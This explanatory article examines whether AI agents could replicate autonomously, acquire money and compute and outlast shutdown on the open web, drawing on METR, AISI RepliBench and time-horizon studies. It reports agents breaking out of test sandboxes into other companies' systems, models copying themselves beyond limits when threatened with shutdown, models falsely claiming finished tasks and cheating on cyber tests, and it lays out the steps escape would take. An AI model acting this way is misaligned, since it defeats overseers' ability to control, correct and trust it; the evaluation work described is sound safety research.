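# Whether AI agents on the open web could improve themselves and acquire resources

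## The claim, and what an agent needs to live on the open web

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, running inside a program that lets it do things such as open web pages, type commands on a computer and send payments. It normally works for a person or company that pays for it and can stop it. Since 2023 researchers have asked how an agent would fare on the internet with nobody in charge of it. The strong form of the claim is that it would, without much difficulty, earn or steal money, rent or hijack computers, copy itself onto them and improve itself along the way, and that it would spread faster than people could shut it down. Researchers call these abilities together autonomous replication and adaptation.

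The term dates from 2023, when hobbyists built the first self-directed agents, such as AutoGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it by four abilities. Without human help, the system has to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The group, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built four agents and set them 12 tasks, all easier than what the definition requires. The agents completed only the easiest. Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from meeting the definition, but warned that the tests could not rule out that the next generation of models might meet it.

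On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that in six to twelve months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage possibly in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ortutay (2026) put the warning to outside experts in an Associated Press article, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry should pace itself, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, though the post Franzen quotes does not repeat the forecast.

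Amodei's forecast overlaps with the strong claim but is not identical to it. A botnet is a network of computers that an intruder has taken over and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. A swarm that hijacks machines in this way doesn't need to earn money to rent them, so Amodei's scenario can come true even if agents turn out to be very bad at business. His forecast is also conditional on the swarm being as misaligned (as far from doing what its makers intended) as the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but more capable.

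Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technology, gave Ortutay a version closer to the strong claim. In his scenario, an agent contacts a company that rents out computers and finds a way to run there, on hardware its maker does not control. Nobody can then switch it off, because it pays its own bill or because whoever is paying has not noticed it. It then spreads by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin. Others think this process has begun. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post for the book of that name, describe the summer of 2026 as a time of autonomous swarms coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. "Resources" is a broad term that could cover both getting into a computer and keeping a model running on it for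 months, which are different abilities.

Sceptics say the agents were pursuing goals that people gave them, in poorly secured tests. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay. Misra said the sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which companies test agents, were extremely lax, and that the agents talked to each other because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the July break-in negligence. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) made the same point about a similar case at Anthropic. Oli Buckley, the security expert interviewed in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, objected to treating a poorly secured test as a sign that AI was rebelling.

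This account of motive is persuasive, and the strong claim doesn't require an agent to have a secret agenda. But the account is less reassuring than it seems. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Misra may well be right that training produced the behaviour, but the agents still pursued a goal people had given them by means those people had not chosen. An agent that needed money or computers to finish an assigned job could go after them for the same reason.

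### What an agent consists of

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the continuations are useful. The weights are stored in an ordinary file, and all anyone needs to run the model is that file and a big enough computer.

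Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the processors and memory it takes are called compute. The size of the weights file sets the minimum memory needed. One of METR's 12 tasks was to install GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on a rented server. At two bytes per weight, its weights file is 12 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the leading models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

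By itself a language model only writes. The scaffold turns it into an agent: instructions, tools, memory and a program that runs everything in a loop. Kinniment and colleagues describe the loop they used, and its outline is still typical:

1. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the actions available to it.
2. The model writes out some reasoning, if it is set up to do so, and then the action it has chosen, for example a command for the computer.
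3. The scaffold carries out the action.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its result to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model, which chooses the next action.

The model in this design retains only the text between steps, so it has to process its whole history again at every step, which gets expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens at the hundredth step and about five million over the whole run. (In general, n steps of k tokens each add up to k × n(n+1)/2.) Model companies reduce the cost by storing computation already done, and scaffolds reduce it by shortening the history. The simplest of METR's agents dropped its earliest actions when the text grew too long, which saves money but can make the agent lose track of what it has tried. An agent with no owner would have to pay for all these tokens itself.

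### Hosted models and open weights

Two agents with identical scaffolds can be in very different situations, depending on where the weights are.

In a hosted agent, the model runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The scaffold may run anywhere, but at every step it sends its text to the company and waits for a response. All four of METR's agents worked this way. A hosted agent can use a very capable model with almost no hardware of its own, but the company can read the traffic, charges for it, and can shut the agent down by closing an account. Copying the scaffold to a hundred machines changes little, because every copy still depends on the same company.

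An open-weight agent runs a model whose weights anyone may download. It can take the weights with it when it moves, and it doesn't depend on a supplier for access to its model. But it has to find enough compute in one place to hold the weights for as long as it runs. It can retrain its own weights if it can pay for that, whereas a hosted agent can change only its scaffold and use whatever customisation its provider sells.

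In Aguirre's story, an agent moves from the company's servers to a rented machine. To do that, a hosted agent would need its weights file, which its maker guards. It could instead set up an open-weight model on the rented machine, but then the model that escapes would be a different one, perhaps weaker. Thickstun's objection about data centres is strong against a runaway copy of a leading model, but much weaker against an agent built on a model small enough to fit on one rented server.

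### Can it, would it, and would it get away with it

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some are asking whether an agent has the skills to do all this, and others whether it would try without being told to. Even an agent that had the skills and did try could fail, because banks, hosting companies, security teams and the police would be working against it.

METR's 2023 tests show how far apart these can be. In one task the agent had to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. The underlying model refused ten times, in about 6 percent of the agent's actions, and each time a human overseer changed the refusal into a promise to go ahead, so that the run could continue. Kinniment and colleagues did this openly, because they were measuring ability and wanted inclination out of the way. They removed resistance as well: the student was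 a volunteer, and the overseers were to intercept the emails and play the student's part. Even a perfect score would have left open whether a real student would have fallen for it. (The agent researched the wrong person.)

Definitions of the danger can leave out resistance too. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes a definition that Anthropic has used, which covers gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, tricking people and keeping itself running as long as no human steps in to stop it. An agent could meet that definition if nobody were looking for it, but be stopped within hours in the real world, where people are looking.

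The arguments above fit these categories fairly well. Misra's point about training concerns inclination, while Thickstun's concerns ability. Resistance is the subject of the other experts who tell Ortutay that cybersecurity is a cat-and-mouse game in which defences improve along with attacks. Inclination also matters less than the public argument suggests, because a person can supply it. Someone who wants a self-spreading agent can download a model's open weights, train out its refusals and instruct it to spread, even if it would never have tried to on its own.

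### Getting out, and living afterwards

"Going rogue" has become the usual phrase for this, but it is too broad. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains it as an AI taking action beyond the task it was asked to perform. That definition covers both an agent that deletes a file nobody mentioned and one that seizes a power grid.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, which Sourbut estimates costs trillions of dollars a year, and society mostly copes. Breaking out means leaving the environment where the developers meant to confine the agent. Both happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and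 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sourbut still considers full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical. The July agents did not fully escape, because although they sent commands to other people's computers, the model generating those commands had not moved and its owner could turn it off.

Living independently is a further step, and it does not always begin with an escape. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out of their definition because weights can leak or be stolen, and they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful afterwards. An open-weight agent has nothing to escape from, since anyone can start one on a rented machine, but it lacks a way to keep paying for that machine. A hosted agent that managed the extraordinary feat of escaping with its own weights would also need to pay for a machine to run on.

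An agent loose on the internet has to complete six tasks to last there. METR's four abilities cover most of them. The agent also has to open accounts and outlast attempts to remove it, because the internet belongs to people who can refuse it access.

| Task | Hosted agent | Open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finish long work without help | Has a leading model to work with; the company can watch the run and end it | Runs unsupervised; has only as good a model as its hardware can hold |
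| 2. Get accounts | Needs an account with the model company, besides any others | Needs accounts with firms that rent out computers and move money, unless it steals access |
| 3. Get money and compute | Pays by the token and needs little hardware | Pays for large machines by the hour, busy or idle, or hijacks them |
| 4. Copy itself | Can copy its scaffold in seconds; has to steal the weights to copy the model | Has to move a very large file to a machine able to run it |
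| 5. Improve itself | Can rewrite its instructions, tools and memory | Can do the same, and can retrain its weights if it finds the compute |
| 6. Outlast removal | Stops everywhere if the company cuts it off | Stops only when people have found and shut down every copy |

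## Dividing the claim into tasks that can be tested

Releasing an agent to see whether it survives would be irresponsible, so evaluators test individual steps that a self-sustaining agent would have to take, each as a task with a pass mark. This method is better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it. An agent that can't do a necessary step can't sustain itself, but one that passes every task may still fail when it has to do them in order, paying its own costs, while people try to stop it.

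### METR's 12 tasks

Kinniment and colleagues chose their 12 tasks with this in mind, and were fairly confident that any agent able to replicate and adapt in the real world could do most or all of them. The easy tasks, which have nothing to do with independence, were to find a password in a computer's files, list the ten most-read BBC articles, and look up a vote count on Wikipedia. Several others were things an independent agent might have to do, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, phoning a number through an online service, or making sure that it restarts after a crash. The hardest were stealing a student's password and retraining a small model to handle longer texts. For most tasks the group gave the agents ready-made accounts, because the agents often failed to open accounts on their own, and that would have hidden what else they could and couldn't do.

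Four agents each attempted 12 tasks, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on the password search, the phone call, the BBC list or the Wikipedia lookup. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but couldn't work out how to access the wallet's credentials. More than half of that agent's failures ended with it repeating itself instead of trying something new. Some agents made up results, including names and email addresses for a company's new employees, or decided that a login was invalid when the mistake was in their own code. In the restart task, one agent tested its script by shutting down a stand-in for the program that ran the agent, so using the script on the real program would have shut down the agent itself.

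By 2024, METR had a suite of 86 tasks in 31 families, meant to test abilities that are prerequisites for dangers such as self-replication. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that METR found no significant gain over GPT-4 when it tested GPT-4o. The method of testing abilities separately has lasted better than that result, because agents are now far more capable. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), they can rebuild some complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks.

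### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, published a more systematic breakdown in 2025. For AISI's *RepliBench*, the researchers adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study accidents. They began with the event they feared, an agent copying itself across the internet, and asked what would have to happen first. They then split each answer again until every piece was small enough to test. This gave them 20 families of related tasks in four domains. (AISI's announcement puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in its text and 86 in a caption.)

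| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example | How the models of early 2025 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or compute for new copies | Open an account with a company that rents out computers | Handled rental sites and cryptocurrency well; sometimes persuaded simulated people to send money; failed the identity check completely |
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a guarded environment | Move a weights file past security of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
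| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies on other machines | Set up a copy that can in turn set up another | Struggled to build a robust deployment from scratch |
| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep lasting access |

AISI tested seven models and charted results for the best five. The agents worked in a sandbox, which imitated outside services where possible, including payment processors and cloud providers (companies that rent out computers). The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each.

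Those percentages are pass@10 scores, which measure the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. A single task reaches 50 percent if each independent try has about a 7 percent chance of success, since 1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5. A family's score also combines several tasks, so a model could get 50 percent by always doing half of them and never doing the rest. AISI describes the models as reliable at many of the core subtasks, so some success rates per try must have been far above 7 percent. But "over half on 15 of 20" doesn't mean that the model usually succeeded at three quarters of what replication takes.

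AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, extended the results to the third quarter of that year, using 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. These success rates aren't directly comparable to the pass@10 scores. The pattern across domains had not changed much. Models did best at getting compute and money, and still struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to them.

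These seem to be the newest published RepliBench scores, and they are more than a year old. Agents have probably improved at copying since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a Palisade Research test in which an agent had to break into a computer and install a working copy of a model there. The success rate rose from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4.

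### From single steps to a chain

RepliBench consists of component tests, each covering one step after the evaluators have done whatever comes before it. In an end-to-end test, the agent has to do every step itself, in order. Whether a test is end-to-end depends on which steps count as the first and last. OpenAI described METR's 2024 tasks as end-to-end because the agent carried each one from start to finish, but each task covered only one component of what an agent would have to do to sustain itself independently.

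Confusion about which tasks were tested can make two experiments look more contradictory than they are. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed RepliBench alongside *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a study of agents copying themselves from one machine to another. They rated RepliBench as weak evidence against the claim that models of the time could replicate autonomously, and the copying study as weak evidence for it. Because the two conflicted, they called the whole question speculative. But the agents in the copying study already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, while RepliBench's models failed on identity checks and guarded weights, which the copying study left out. Both results can be right, because the models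 of early 2025 could do a small part of the replication process when someone had removed the obstacles, but could not do all of it.

How much a set of component scores implies about the whole route is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a job has five steps and an agent succeeds at each with a probability of 80 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all five in one run is

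0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

The agent fails about two times out of three when it tries the whole job once. If it gets ten independent tries, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − 0.33)^10 ≈ 0.02, so it has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. How capable the agent appears therefore depends on which of these success rates is quoted.

Both numbers assume that steps fail independently, which is rarely true. If 20 of 100 runs fail at each step, 80 complete the chain when the same 20 fail every time, but none do when each step stops a different 20. Component scores of 80 percent are compatible with anything from 0 to 80 percent for the chain, and 33 percent is the result under independence. Shared skills raise the true figure, because an agent that is good with a command line will do well at several steps. Earlier mistakes lower it, because a component test starts from a clean state,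 whereas an agent halfway along a chain has to work with whatever it did before, such as an account it registered to an email address it can't read.

Recovering from failures matters at least as much. If the agent notices each failure and gets one fresh try at that step, its chance of completing each step rises from 80 to 96 percent, and its chance of finishing the chain rises from 33 to about 82 percent. METR's 2023 agents got little of this benefit because they were stuck in loops. The importance of recovery is also why METR's definition of autonomous replication includes recognising that a strategy has failed.

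The 98 percent figure assumes that each try is independent. If the agent would always succeed in a third of situations and never in the others, ten tries in the same situation would leave its overall chance of success at 33 percent. For example, an agent that can't produce what an identity check requires will fail that check all ten times.

Outside a laboratory, failures also have consequences. A bank or hosting company that notices a botched attempt can close the account and look for others like it. Let p be the chance of success on each try, and d the chance that a failed try gets the agent noticed and permanently banned. With as many tries as it can get, the agent eventually succeeds with probability

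p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If p is 33 percent and d is 50 percent, the result is about 50 percent. If every failure leads to a ban, the result drops to 33 percent.

So the single-run figure is more accurate for one agent facing alert defenders, and the ten-try figure for someone who starts many agents and needs only one to get through. Even then, the defenders may learn from the first few failures and stop the rest. Scores like RepliBench's are misleading here because they already allow for ten tries. If four independent steps each have a pass@10 of 50 percent, each succeeds about 7 percent of the time on a single try. A single run through all four would then succeed about one time in 50,000, not the one time in 16 that multiplying the pass@10 scores suggests.

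### What else to check in a result

Once a result reaches the news, it is easy to lose sight of whether anyone told the agent to do it. METR's simplest 2023 agent had standing instructions that its ultimate goal was to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". That works for testing what an agent can do, but testing what it is inclined to do requires giving it an ordinary job in which copying itself is one option.

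*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises such an experiment. The agents had to keep a service running under changing load, using software that companies use to run programs across many machines, and nobody told them to replicate. Some models made copies without restraint, while others of similar ability respected the limits. Threatening an agent with shutdown could make it resume copying even when copying was prohibited. This is better evidence about inclination than an experiment that instructs agents to copy themselves, but it is still ambiguous, because a competent engineer would also add copies to handle a surge in traffic. In its own testing up to late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

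The difficulty of the target can affect a score as much as the choice of model. In RepliBench, the best model's count fell from 15 families to 9 on the hardest versions. Those defences were fixed, whereas a real company also investigates and responds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took such responses into account. In a passage that Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes, METR judged that agents of that period could not have hidden a sizeable unauthorised deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It also warned that this could change quickly. The judgement concerns agents inside companies with strong reasons to look for them, so it doesn't apply to a copy on a server that nobody checks.

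Simulated services distort results in other ways. An imitation cloud provider has no fraud department and no history of abuse to learn from, so an agent that passes there may still fail with a real provider. METR's 2023 agents were weak, but they dealt with some real websites, and a security check deterred one of them from signing up with a web host. Simulation can also lower scores. AISI saw models notice that they were in a simulated environment and refuse to finish the task.

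Evaluators have good reasons not to test agents on the open web. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, none of which scored high on external validity, meaning how well a finding carries over to the real world. They suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous abilities could score high.

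A score tends to underestimate what a model could do, because someone may build a better agent from the same weights. When AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13 percent as many tokens as the original to reach a 25 percent success rate. Kinniment and colleagues made the same point about their own results and added that someone could also retrain the model for the job. Some failures on RepliBench came from models that stopped early or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, and a model without those habits would score higher.

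Other errors make scores too high. Some models tested on RepliBench reported finishing tasks they had not begun, which inflates their scores if the grader believes them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI later tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. An agent that finds a shortcut shows some ingenuity, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure. Simplified tasks also exaggerate how well an agent would do outside the test. AISI cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

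A failed component test is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the routes to replication that require the tested step. AISI says that a model unable to do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but that conclusion depends on its own account of what replication takes. An open-weight agent doesn't have to steal its weights, and one that hijacks machines may never face a bank's identity check.

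### A scale for how far an agent has got

An agent's test scores don't readily show how independent it is. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, sorts models into levels by their performance on its tasks. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead ask what an agent still needs people for.

Qu and colleagues' "self-sovereign agent" has four properties. It works without a person overseeing it in real time, and it gets and spends enough resources to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It can also move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it adapts its behaviour and tools when conditions change. They arrange these properties into four levels, each adding one to the level before.

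| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a human sponsor's accounts, money and compute | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | Whoever controls its host or account shuts it down, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies that carry on its work, faster than people remove them | Conditions change and its methods stop working |
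| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code, and test the changes | No single person or company |

The right-hand column is the most useful part. At level 2, an agent could be rich and still disappear when its hosting company closes one account. The order of the levels is less convincing because it assumes that an agent earns money before it copies itself. An agent that breaks into computers can copy itself without earning anything, as the agents in Palisade's test did. Those agents met part of level 3's requirements and none of level 2's. It makes more sense to record which of the four properties an agent has than to give it a single level.

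The properties also describe continued operation, which a component test can't establish. An agent that rents a server once with an evaluator's money has shown a skill that level 2 needs, but it hasn't reached level 2. Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility because most of the components exist, but they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They attribute much of the difficulty to poor reliability over long runs. Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows. Models had a related problem in the SOCK tests in 2025, where they had trouble retaining the context of what they were doing and so struggled to keep replicating.

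## Finishing long tasks without human help

An agent with no owner has many small tasks, such as paying for its server, answering a customer, or moving money before a bill falls due. Few would take a person more than an hour, but together they form a long task because each depends on what the agent did earlier, perhaps weeks earlier, and nobody is there to correct its mistakes. Botching a customer's job loses the agent a fee, but it may lose everything if it loses the key to its wallet or forgets which account pays for its server.

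METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, makes a similar distinction. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, by METR's definition, later steps make sense only to someone who knows what has already happened, as when debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals another fault. An independent agent would have both kinds of work. The calculations below apply to tasks with connected steps, and are too pessimistic for sets of separate jobs in which a few failures are acceptable.

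### How small errors add up

Each pass through an agent's loop is a step that can go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37) and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries. To complete 1,000 steps half the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 1,400 steps.

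Steps are awkward to count, since one agent may do with a single command what another does with twenty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by how long they take a person, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then halves over every equal stretch, the way a radioactive substance decays:

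success rate = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Ord found that this formula fitted METR's data on research and engineering tasks well.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the newest horizon, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours of human work, or one working week. An agent running nonstop for a week at human speed would do 168 hours of work, and the formula gives it a 0.5^(168/40) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent, chance of doing so without a fatal mistake. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working three times as fast would do about 500 hours' worth of human work in a week, and its chance of avoiding a fatal mistake would be about one in 6,000.

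Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

This is the original formula when k = 1, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout, but k hardly changed. The table applies these values to a 40-hour horizon, assuming that k is still about 0.6 for the newest models.

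| Length of task (human working time) | Agent, constant failure rate (k = 1) | Agent, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Person with the same horizon (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 77% | 68% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 168 hours | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| 504 hours | 0.02% | 4% | 17% |

So the original formula underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Reliability on short tasks matters to an independent agent because some chores, such as paying for the server, have to succeed nearly every time. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. With k = 0.6, that limit falls to about two minutes. Both numbers are uncertain. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99 percent horizons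 20 times longer, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

The failure rate may be falling because agents notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent errs in 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from one in 23,000 to about 37 percent. Qu and colleagues cite a case where agents, with little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. Compilers suit agents well because an agent can test one by compiling other programs and checking whether they work.

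Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent fails early on the ones it can't do, so the tasks still running after many hours are mostly those that suit it. METR found something like this with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If this is the main reason, an agent that has lasted a month has done so because it was in a situation it could handle, not because it became more careful. It could still fail if that situation changes.

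### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
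3. It puts the model in a suitable scaffold and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by cheating.
4. It fits a curve relating the success rate to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve. A horizon of 40 hours therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do. It does not mean that the agent can run for 40 hours, or that it needs that long.

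GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours in November 2025, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 followed less than three months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

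*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, presents new measurements of public models' skills relevant to AI research. It is the source of the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal adds that the horizon of the leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 168 hours in about seven and a half months, or by July 2027.

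Such extrapolations can err in either direction, but recent ones have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and put 40 hours near the top of the likely range. By November the best models had reached 40 hours.

The 80 percent horizon is much shorter. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. That is less than a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Ord's original formula would have predicted 44 minutes, and the version with k = 0.6 would have predicted 21 minutes. If GPT-5's ratio holds for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, that model can do tasks of about seven hours with 80 percent reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the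 result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

### Doubts about the measurements

Few tasks in METR's set are long enough to challenge the newest models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the 2025 version, counted only 14 in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. A company could also train its model on the kinds of task METR uses. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the margins of error are too wide to separate models that obviously differ. For example, the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

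METR has largely accepted this criticism. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates of how long people would need, so the working-week figure depends partly on the accuracy of those estimates.

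The human timings are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the timings were off by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the speed of progress is better established than the length of the horizons. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

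METR found a mistake in its own curve-fitting. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, while older models' figures changed less.

An unsupervised agent's chance of finishing a long task depends heavily on its time horizon, which is uncertain. Under Ord's original formula, the chance of completing 168 hours of connected work is about 0.1 percent if the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, and 28 percent if it is 2.3 times longer.

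The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on estimates of how fast models improved while their horizons were short. Estimates of recent growth are less affected, because difficulty rises fairly steadily outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

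### Clean tasks and messy ones

A larger concern is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. Its timings also describe someone new to a project, such as a freelancer in the first week, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, a reading that METR rejects.

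The November update included direct tests of judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

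OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents perform on its internal research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that these agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeed 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs, but fail 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference.

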